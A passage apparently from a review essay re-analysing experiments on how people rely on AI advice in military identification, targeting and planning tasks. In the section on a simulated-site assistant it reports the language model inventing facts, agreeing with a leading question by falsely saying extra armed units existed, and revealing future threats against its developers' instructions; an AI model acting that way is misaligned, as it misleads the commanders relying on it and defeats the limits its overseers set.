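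The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so the advice was right about half the time. The experiment varied the adviser's reputation but not its accuracy, and the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn did not report decision times or confidence ratings. They used the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it measures skill.

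Their main result is how often people switched answers after advice, which was 23% of the time. Random advice contradicts half of all first answers, however good the person is. If q is the share of first answers that are right, then:

chance of disagreement = ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

The first term covers cases where the advice was right and the person's initial answer was wrong, and the second covers the reverse. So if people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements.

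The adviser's description made little difference. People switched more often for a well-tested adviser than for one still in testing, but by less than two percentage points. They switched most for the human among well-tested advisers, but more for the AI among advisers still in testing. This pattern does not look like a general aversion to machines.

Respondents' skill mattered more. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. But the average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse, on average, by copying another guess, so a high switching rate is not in itself evidence of over-reliance.

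### The curve relating AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more balanced. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. To test this prediction, they scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1, using quiz questions, exposure to the subject, programming experience and use of AI applications.

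In the statistical model, as predicted, the chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

The fall among experts is less certain than it appears from these figures. Going by the published coefficients, 16% is the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the prediction is about 19%, almost the same as for complete beginners. The sample also included few experts, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, but they peak at a score of about 0.2, whereas the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42.

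The curve also shows only how often people switched, which doesn't reveal whether they were right to. A beginner who switches 20% of the time and an expert who switches 19% of the time could differ completely in which advice they accept. According to the appendix, among people with low practice scores, the share of AI-prompted switches that ended on the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People who knew more about AI may have chosen better when to switch. Their first answers could also have been wrong more often, because advice that contradicts a wrong answer is always right in a task with two options.

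### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

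| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Counted as following wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm aversion. They also conclude that both groups reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice.

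The figures for wrong advice are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, not just those in which the advice was wrong. In the paper's model of only the rounds with wrong advice, which adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%).

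Even these rates understate over-reliance, because they include people whose first answer was wrong and who had no right answer to give up. The paper does not report how accurate the first answers were, but practice scores, which averaged 52% for the public and 77% for the cadets, are a rough guide. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, people who had the right answer gave it up about 35% of the time in the public sample and 11% of the time among cadets. Time pressure and the partly covered pictures probably made the cadets' first answers less accurate than their practice answers, which would raise their figure somewhat. But the correction raises the public's rate more than the cadets', so the published comparison probably understates the cadets' advantage over this public sample. The main weakness is the small number of mistakes, since the cadets' rate rests on 20 decisions.

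### Agreement counted as rejection

The figures for right advice are much less reliable, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identifies an aircraft, hears the AI agree and keeps her answer would not count as following the advice.

The paper does not say how it classified such cases, but the totals show that it almost certainly counted them as rejections. The advice was right in about half the rounds, or roughly 258 of the cadets' 516. For 229 of those to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong about 89% of the time. They got 77% right in practice, and random guessing would have produced 50%. The public's figures are implausible for the same reason, with 718 supposed rejections in roughly 796 rounds.

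Under this scoring, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would count as algorithm-averse in about half of all rounds. That is why the two groups' figures are so close, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Both mostly reflect how often the advice was right and people kept their answers, whether or not they had reason to change them.

The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that cadets under-rely on AI as much as the public does, or that either group under-relies more than it over-relies. The true rates can't be calculated from the published totals, because they depend heavily on how many rounds had right advice. If the cadets received right advice in 258 rounds, they switched to it 29 times, but if they received it in 270, they switched 41 times. Anyone with the raw data could calculate the rates by keeping only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer.

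### Two different switching rates

The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after advice. In its summary tables, the rate is 23% for the public and 14% for cadets. In its discussion of the results, the rates are 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for cadets, again for AI and human advice combined.

The lower figures are about half the higher ones, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. The gap would be about this size if the lower figures counted only switches towards wrong advice, but that is doubtful because the paper says this part of the analysis ignored whether the advice was right. The higher figures are more likely to be the true totals, because they agree with the 23% that Horowitz and Kahn reported for all 9,000 respondents. They imply that cadets switched in at most about 28% of disagreements, compared with 46% for the public. In both sets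 of figures, cadets switched about 40% less often than the public.

The lower set also contains the main evidence for the paper's claim that cadets are better calibrated. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%, respectively. Both kinds of adviser were right half the time, so the cadets were responding to the description. Listening more to a tested system is reasonable, but here it could not improve their decisions. The experiment did not test whether cadets would follow an accurate system more than an inaccurate one.

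Cadets were also cautious about human advice. They switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference that was not significant.

### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred to the AI much more often in a simulated drone war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and another with 423 American adults online. None of them took part as military personnel, and the researchers say the task does not resemble real target identification. They wanted to create a hard decision with grave stakes, and showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

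In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each one showed whether enemies or civilians occupied the place. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

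The robot described itself as fallible, but it did not actually process the images. It disagreed with half of the participants' first answers, regardless of whether those answers were correct. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. They could look at the photograph for as long as they wanted, and the main results do not include decision times.

| | Students | Online adults |
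|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision on firing reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A decision on firing counts as reversed if it contradicts the participant's first identification, for example if they first identified civilians and then fired. Participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

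Holbrook and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as about 20 percentage points, but that figure covers only the trials on which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, including the half on which it agreed and changed almost nothing, the loss was about 9 points for the students and 12 for the online adults.

The students were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, only about 46% of their final answers after a disagreement would have been right, but the actual figure was 53.8%. The second experiment's results are harder to reconcile. The paper says that people were less likely to reverse right answers, yet the reported share of right final answers is below the roughly 45% that equal reversal rates would have produced. Perhaps first answers happened to be unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed.

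Deferring to the robot may have been reasonable. People had only a fading memory of a symbol to go on, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. A participant could in principle have noticed that something was wrong, because two judges who make independent mistakes and agree only half the time can't both be better than chance. But that is hard to infer from 12 trials, and someone unsure of their own memory might well have concluded that they were the one guessing. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could work out the answer from the picture, which may be why they deferred less.

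The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people reversed their decisions. Students reversed theirs about as often when the robot was a life-sized humanoid in the room as when it was projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of identifications after a humanoid disagreed and 65.1% after a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

In both experiments, people were less willing to change their judgment when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. The robot's advice had more influence when it favored holding fire than when it favored attacking. For an armed force, over-reliance on advice to hold fire is less worrying than over-reliance on advice to attack, although in the scenario sparing an enemy also led to civilian deaths.

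### Confidence that follows agreement

Participants rated their confidence in every decision twice, so this is one of the few studies in which confidence can be matched to particular decisions. The table shows the average change from the first rating to the second, in points out of 100.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Robot agreed, person kept the answer | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Robot disagreed, person kept the answer | −9.5 | −8.4 |
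| Robot disagreed, person switched | −0.5 | +4.0 |

The robot's agreement carried no information, but it raised confidence by 16 points. An officer who makes a mistaken identification and receives this kind of agreement becomes more confident in the mistake. Scoring based on changed answers does not detect this harm, because the officer's answer stays the same.

People who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Students who reversed an answer had rated their confidence at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Reversing did not make the students more confident in the decision. They seem to have followed the robot's advice while still doubting it, so a commander who asked how sure they were would have received a useful warning.

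### Chatbot answers to reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar rise in confidence with a chatbot. They ran three experiments using puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. The puzzles were not military and did not involve life-or-death decisions, even fictional ones. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and to state the tempting wrong one confidently on others.

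The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants also did not have to commit to an answer before asking it, so the experiment was not a judge-then-revise study. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could use it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. Its wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If they did harm only on puzzles where people opened the chatbot, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points, which is large but much smaller than four in five.

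People with access to the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without, although about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence on every puzzle, and the ratings averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without. People were more often right when they were more confident, but their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

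The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% under the time limit and 46.9% with no limit. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about equally often, 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% with no limit.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". Defense One appears to describe the same research, but its claim that people relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong goes further than these results. Some participants in the third experiment learned after each answer whether it was correct, so they had reason to suspect the chatbot, but nobody told them in advance that a particular answer was false.

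### Does training explain the cadets' results?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. All the cadets had this training and the study had no comparable group without it, so the effect of training can't be separated from other differences between cadets and survey respondents.

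One such difference is the date, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that the cadets scored higher for AI background partly because of greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. If exposure changes how people treat AI advice, as Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies, a public sample from 2025 might have behaved differently, though it's hard to say in which direction.

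The results with human advisers suggest that the date is not the main explanation. Cadets also switched much less often than the public after advice from a human analyst, 6.1% of the time compared with 11.1%. Years of exposure to chatbots should have little effect on how people respond to a human analyst. The same comparison is also evidence against AI lessons as the cause.

Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along the curve towards good calibration, but the cadets' average score for AI background was 0.41, almost exactly where Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve peaks and switching should be most common. The two papers weight the index slightly differently, and the unadjusted averages, which peak earlier, fit the cadets better. More direct evidence comes from the model that compared cadets with the public, in which neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong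 advice.

Skill at the task is a more likely explanation. The cadets' practice scores were far higher than the public's, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need an adviser less. The gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its effect. Effort may matter too. Cadets expect to use such systems in combat, while the public sample scored 52% on clear pictures with no time limit and probably included people who were not trying very hard. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey.

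Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help separate the effects of selection from those of training. Randomly assigning some cadets to a course on using AI advice would be better still.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to such a test, although it used puzzles and no training course. Some of the 450 participants, chosen at random, received a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

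The same participants also got 64.2% right on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% for the others. They seem to have caught more of the chatbot's mistakes largely because they worked harder on the puzzles themselves. In the first experiment, too, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. If aircraft recognition works the same way, practice at identifying aircraft may protect officers from bad advice more than lessons about AI would, but nobody has yet compared the two.

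## Decisions to open fire or approve a strike by military participants

Two research teams asked military participants to decide whether to open fire or approve a strike, whereas the West Point cadets only identified aircraft. Australian officer cadets chose whether to fire at people in filmed scenes, with on-screen labels that were sometimes wrong. Israeli personnel chose whether to approve strikes based on information from a machine or from human intelligence officers. Only the Australian team could score the decisions against a ground truth.

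### Filmed threats and a remote gun

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied software that detects and labels objects in video. In August and September 2024, 81 volunteers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short clips of possible threats on a computer screen. Most were in their third year of study, and only four had combat experience.

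Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire. They could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were warned in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

The cadets saw 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. In six of them, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera and approached a soldier. In the other six, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a soldier. The object appeared in the last part of the clip. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a rifle or a gun, and holding fire as correct if the person had a camera or a phone.

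This scoring may not match the rule of engagement perfectly. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article on the same experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, gives the example of a person aiming a rifle at friendly forces, which is clearly hostile. But if some of the armed people only carried their weapons, a cadet who remembered the warning about civilians could have held fire for a good reason and still lost the point.

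The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial product, but the researchers wrote them in advance. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had an incorrect one and a third had none, so about half of the labels were correct.

The researchers found no effect of the labels in the first round, which had 54 cadets. They suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with 27 other cadets.

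### Similar scores with right, wrong and no labels

This is how often the cadets decided correctly:

| | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

The figures for each label almost certainly cover both kinds of clip, because they average out to the overall scores and cadets got only 61% of the clear cabin clips right. The paper, however, presents these figures as results for the cabin clips alone.

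The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. In the blurred round, the percentages correspond to 75, 78 and 72 correct decisions out of 108, and participants did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones.

What the person was holding mattered far more. The next table gives the researchers' estimates of correct decisions for one incorrectly labeled version of each scene.

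| Object | Correct decision | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* tentatively concludes that cadets mistook a long-lens camera for the rifle they had seen in other clips.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the cadets were hesitant to shoot. They report that in the clear round cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. Those figures can't be right as described, because cadets shot most of the people holding cameras. They make sense if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% is the share of shots that were correct. On that reading, cadets were too ready to shoot,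 because they fired in roughly 70% of clips when only half contained a threat, and nearly a third of their shots hit someone who was unarmed.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Dobos and colleagues write that the labels "made no detectable difference" to the cadets' decisions. With 81 participants, that could mean either that the labels had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

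If cadets followed the label in some share of the clips and used their own judgement in the rest, their accuracy would be higher with correct labels than with incorrect ones by exactly that share. Over both rounds, the difference was less than one percentage point. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives an upper limit of about 8 points. The sample was therefore large enough to rule out the kind of widespread deference that Holbrook and colleagues found with their robot.

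The experiment was too small to show whether labels helped cadets judge people holding cameras, which is where they needed help. The researchers don't break down the camera clips by label. They assume in their statistical model that a label affects the odds of a correct decision equally whatever the person is holding. In the clear clips, cadets given an incorrect label made the right decision about a person in uniform with a camera 32% of the time. Even if the assumption holds, the published standard errors are large enough that a correct label could have raised that to about half or lowered it to about a fifth without the experiment detecting the difference.

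Having any label at all may also have made a difference. In the blurred cabin clips, cadets did worse without a label, and the estimate was about 1.8 standard errors from zero. The researchers treat this as not significant, but they count an effect of clothing as significant at the same distance from zero. If the label effect is real, even wrong labels helped, perhaps by drawing attention to the object. It is more likely to be chance, because the researchers tested eight label effects, and if these were independent, at least one would land this far from zero by chance almost half the time.

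### Did the cadets ignore the labels?

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes so much that they gave the labels little or no weight. This fits the clips with the gun and the phone, where more than 90% of decisions were correct over the two rounds. It also fits the camera clips, where cadets apparently thought they could see for themselves whether there was a threat, but could not. According to the researchers' model, they shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten in the clear clips, even when the label was correct. If they had seen the object and read the label, this was under-reliance on the label.

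Their general distrust of the labels was reasonable, though. The briefing covered the limits of AI target recognition, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The first incorrect label usually came early, since a cadet who saw four correct and four incorrect labels in random order had a 79% chance of getting an incorrect one within the first two. The experiment shows how cadets treat software that is correct only half the time, so it is weak evidence about how they would treat a more accurate system. The researchers recommend making the labels 80% accurate in future experiments.

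The cadets did not say that they had ignored the labels. After each clip, they reported whether the label had affected their decision:

| | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, clear clips | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Incorrect label, clear clips | 19.4% | 34.2% |
| Correct label, blurred clips | 37.7% | 24.5% |
| Incorrect label, blurred clips | 22.1% | 45.2% |

In the blurred round, cadets reported that the label had some effect after more than 60% of labelled clips. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think cadets called a label positive when it agreed with what they had already concluded and negative when it contradicted them. If so, cadets read the labels and compared them with their own judgement, but seldom changed their minds. A label can also affect someone without changing their decision, for example by making them hesitate.

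Decision times might have revealed such hesitation. Each clip ended when the cadet fired, and the researchers recorded the click, but they do not report how long cadets took. The times would also show whether some cadets shot the person before the camera was visible, in which case they made the mistake without misreading the object or rejecting a label. Some participants complained that the clips were slow and gave no sense of urgency. They had up to 20 seconds to look at one person, so they needed a label less than a gunner with two seconds would.

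To measure confidence, the researchers asked cadets whether they agreed, disagreed, or neither agreed nor disagreed that they had made the right decision. Cadets were somewhat more confident when they were right, but most were also confident when they were wrong, so an officer supervising them could not have relied on their confidence to find the mistaken shots. The labels, even the incorrect ones, made little difference to their confidence.

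The cadets in the blurred round were more confident than those in the clear round, although they made more mistakes. Experience, rather than poor visibility, might entirely explain their higher confidence, since a third of them said they had experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11% of the cadets in the clear round.

### Approving strikes with a replica of a targeting system

Unlike a gunner, who can see the target, an officer who approves an air strike may have only a summary prepared by someone else and no way to examine the evidence directly. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied this situation in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026).

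Researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the design as an experimental survey. Participants received intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts and assessed it.

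According to Shereshevsky's (2026) summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract says only that explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI.

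According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. The commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and that participants' certainty about their decisions was related to their technological literacy. That relationship concerns differences between people, so it does not show whether AI advice changed anyone's certainty.

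This description suggests that the extra data appeared only in the second experiment. If so, the evidence that the data closed the gap is weaker than it looks, because the participants or scenarios might also have differed between the two experiments.

The explanation is still plausible, because a participant who knows little about a target except who recommended it has to judge the recommendation by its source. The source matters less when the participant has three pieces of evidence to examine.

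According to the abstract, the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but approval rates alone can't show that or whether decisions improved. A gap between two approval rates can close because people approve more of the strikes recommended by the machine or fewer of those recommended by analysts. In planning tasks, extra detail helped people accept good advice but did little to help them reject bad advice.

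### A preference between sources is not under-reliance

In the Israeli experiments, unlike the Australian one, no recommendation was known to be right or wrong, so the results can show algorithm aversion but not under-reliance.

The same approval rates can reflect too little or too much reliance on an AI, depending on how often its recommendations are sound. In a hypothetical example, officers approve 70% of strikes recommended by human analysts and 55% of those recommended by an AI. If 70% of the recommendations from each source were sound, the officers may be rejecting good advice from the AI. If only half of the AI's recommendations were sound, the officers are still approving too many of them.

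The experiments also can't rule out over-reliance. Shereshevsky writes that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. They found no sign that personnel favour machines over people, but because the experiments included no recommendations known to be wrong, they could not count how often anyone accepted a bad one.

Participants could also be justified in trusting the machine less than the analyst if they believe that intelligence officers make fewer mistakes, or would have noticed a school next to the target. Whether they are right depends on the real system and analysts.

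### Why higher stakes might widen the gap

The gap could widen without any change in trust, so the results on collateral damage do not show that people trust AI less when more lives are at risk.

Suppose an officer thinks that a human analyst identifies targets correctly 90% of the time and an AI 80% of the time. She approves a strike only if the expected military gain exceeds the expected harm to civilians:

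p × V > H

p is the chance that the target is genuine, V is the military value of hitting it, and H is the civilian harm, measured on the same scale. This is a simplification, because the law of war has no such common scale. If the harm is half the value of the target, she needs to be more than 50% sure, and she approves recommendations from both sources. If the harm is 85% of the value, she needs to be more than 85% sure, and she approves only the analyst's recommendation. Her trust in each source is the same in both cases, but the small difference in trust between them affects her decision only in the second.

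By the same reasoning, the gap should shrink again when the harm is extreme, because she would then reject both. An experiment with several levels of expected harm could test this.

High stakes could also make people rely on machines more. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss moral buffering, the tendency to hand a painful decision to a system so that it shares the blame if things go wrong. The Israeli results seem to count against this, because participants were least willing to follow the AI when the most civilians were at risk. But a human analyst can also take some of the blame, so a proper test would compare people who get a recommendation with people who decide alone. The Australian team proposes making the consequences of a mistake more serious to see whether participants shift responsibility to the software.

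High stakes don't always prevent over-reliance. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone scenario, people usually deferred to the robot despite the risk of killing civilians, but they had little evidence of their own. Having usable evidence may do more to prevent over-reliance than knowing that lives are at risk, which would also fit the effect of extra information on the Israeli personnel.

### The rubber-stamp argument

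Shereshevsky mainly disputes an assumption he finds throughout the legal and ethical literature, that people will approve whatever an AI targeting system recommends. He argues that scholars repeat this without evidence and overlook research in which people were reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk decisions.

Shereshevsky's results count against a simple version of the assumption, in which personnel approve the machine's recommendations automatically. Their approval depended on the expected civilian harm, and it was lower for the machine's recommendations than for those of human analysts. The participants were military personnel, and there were many more of them than in the Australian experiment, but Shereshevsky calls his work a single study with clear limitations.

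A lower approval rate for AI recommendations than for those of human analysts does not prove that people reviewed the AI's recommendations carefully. For example, personnel who approved 95% of the strikes recommended by analysts and 90% of those recommended by AI would show algorithm aversion but still approve nearly everything. To find out whether people approve recommendations without scrutiny, researchers need to deliberately include bad ones and count how many are approved.

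The more serious objection is about how quickly operators make decisions. Another reader of Schneier's post points out that the paper itself cites reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that allegedly marked more than 37,000 people as targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. According to those reports, many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The people who described these minimal checks were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

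If the reports are accurate, workload explains much of the difference between reported practice and the experiment. Reviewing 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Participants in the experiment assessed only a handful of hypothetical strikes, with no queue waiting and no commander asking for more targets. People who distrust a machine in a survey might still approve its recommendations at the end of a long shift. Participants may also have behaved differently because researchers were watching.

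This objection has not been tested either. Neither the Australian nor the Israeli experiment reproduced the fatigue of approving strikes for weeks. Time pressure alone does not always make people more compliant. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, though solving a few puzzles quickly is not much like approving strikes for weeks.

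Shereshevsky argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that the speed of these systems is a bigger danger than deference to them. In his example, human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 in a year. Officers who approved 80% of the analysts' targets would authorise 80 strikes. If they distrusted the AI system and approved only 10% of its targets, they would still authorise more than 1,800.

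## Wargames and staff exercises with working AI tools

When advice comes from a working AI tool rather than a researcher's script, the errors are realistic, but researchers can't control them and must check every output to count them. Plans are hard to check because several may be good, and a bad one may look fine until someone tries it.

Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it. Two people in the same exercise may therefore get different advice. If people do worse with such a tool, they may have received wrong advice, ignored correct advice, or lost time reading the advice.

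### Protecting a simulated site

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested an assistant built from OpenAI's language models. The researchers came from the simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, responded to intruders, attacks, environmental hazards and false alarms at a secure site. They had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. For each threat, they had to send a unit to identify it, then send whatever units were needed to resolve it.

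Each person did four sessions, two with the assistant and two without, and the order varied between people. In the easy sessions, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. The hard sessions had 14 threats, and several could be active at once.

The assistant combined three language models. The first wrote a full plan at the start, using the scenario's rules, a list of the threats and US Army manuals. When the situation changed, the second used that plan to suggest a next step within about ten seconds. The third answered typed questions. Participants could ignore all of the assistant's output.

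| | Easy, no assistant | Easy, assistant | Hard, no assistant | Hard, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time to investigate | 40.7 s | 47.5 s | 73.3 s | 73.1 s |
| Average time from investigation to resolution | 69.1 s | 89.6 s | 64.1 s | 50.6 s |

The assistant made a statistically significant difference to only one of these measures. In the hard sessions, participants with the assistant investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats. The paper concludes that performance was comparable across conditions, which fits the times and the number of threats resolved but not the number investigated.

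The investigation times may also make the assistant look better than it was. They were measured from when a threat appeared to when a unit first investigated it, so threats that nobody investigated had no recorded time. In the hard sessions, the averages leave out about a third of the threats with the assistant and about a sixth without it. Counting the missed threats as long waits would have made people look slower with the assistant.

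### Attention and workload

An eye tracker showed that participants spent about a fifth of their viewing time on the assistant's window. In the hard sessions this was 92 seconds, nearly all of which they would otherwise have spent watching the situation. Time on the map fell from 386 to 312 seconds, and time on the window with threat reports fell from 92 to 65.

Price and colleagues think this distraction explains why people investigated fewer threats. That seems likely, but they did not report whether the people who looked at the assistant most also missed the most threats. Bad advice could have contributed too.

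The assistant gave participants little help for the attention it required. Its suggestions appeared as dense text in a separate window. It had no data on where units and threats were, so it could set priorities only from descriptions of the threats. Most threats required the same response, sending a suitable unit and leaving it there, which participants could work out for themselves. Participants typed about one substantive question per session.

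Recommendations sped up correct decisions in the planning experiments described earlier, where the aid did arithmetic that people would otherwise have done themselves and nothing else happened while they read its answer. At the simulated site, new threats kept appearing while participants read.

In the easy sessions, participants rated their overall workload at 51 out of 100 with the assistant and 39 without it. In the hard sessions, they rated it at 71 with the assistant and 66 without it. The assistant's overall effect on workload was not significant, but participants felt significantly more rushed when they had it. They were new to both the simulation and the assistant, so practised users might find it less of a burden.

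Average trust in the assistant fell from 70 in the easy sessions to 52.5 in the hard ones. Its advice may have been worse when several threats overlapped, or participants may have had less time to use it. The study can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not score the accuracy of the advice. They also did not ask participants how confident they were in their own decisions.

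### Facts the assistant invented

The research team read the assistant's logs and judged most of its suggestions credible, but also found invented facts. In one answer, the assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. Nobody had given it the entrance's location, and in some other answers it correctly said that it did not have this information.

In another case, someone asked whether more armed units were available, and the assistant replied that they were, although its instructions listed only one. This seems the more dangerous of the two mistakes, because a commander who expects a second unit may be readier to commit the first. Price and colleagues link it to the tendency of language models to agree with their users. If that is right, such a tool is less accurate when officers ask leading questions.

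The assistant could also reveal threats that had not appeared yet, because it had read the scenario files. The developers had instructed it not to, but it sometimes did. The scenario files gave it better information about the future than any real system could have, yet its users still did no better than people working alone.

### Intelligence analysis under time pressure

A language-model tool was much more useful in an experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 German soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security. They excluded one for technical reasons, which left 14 with AI support and 15 without.

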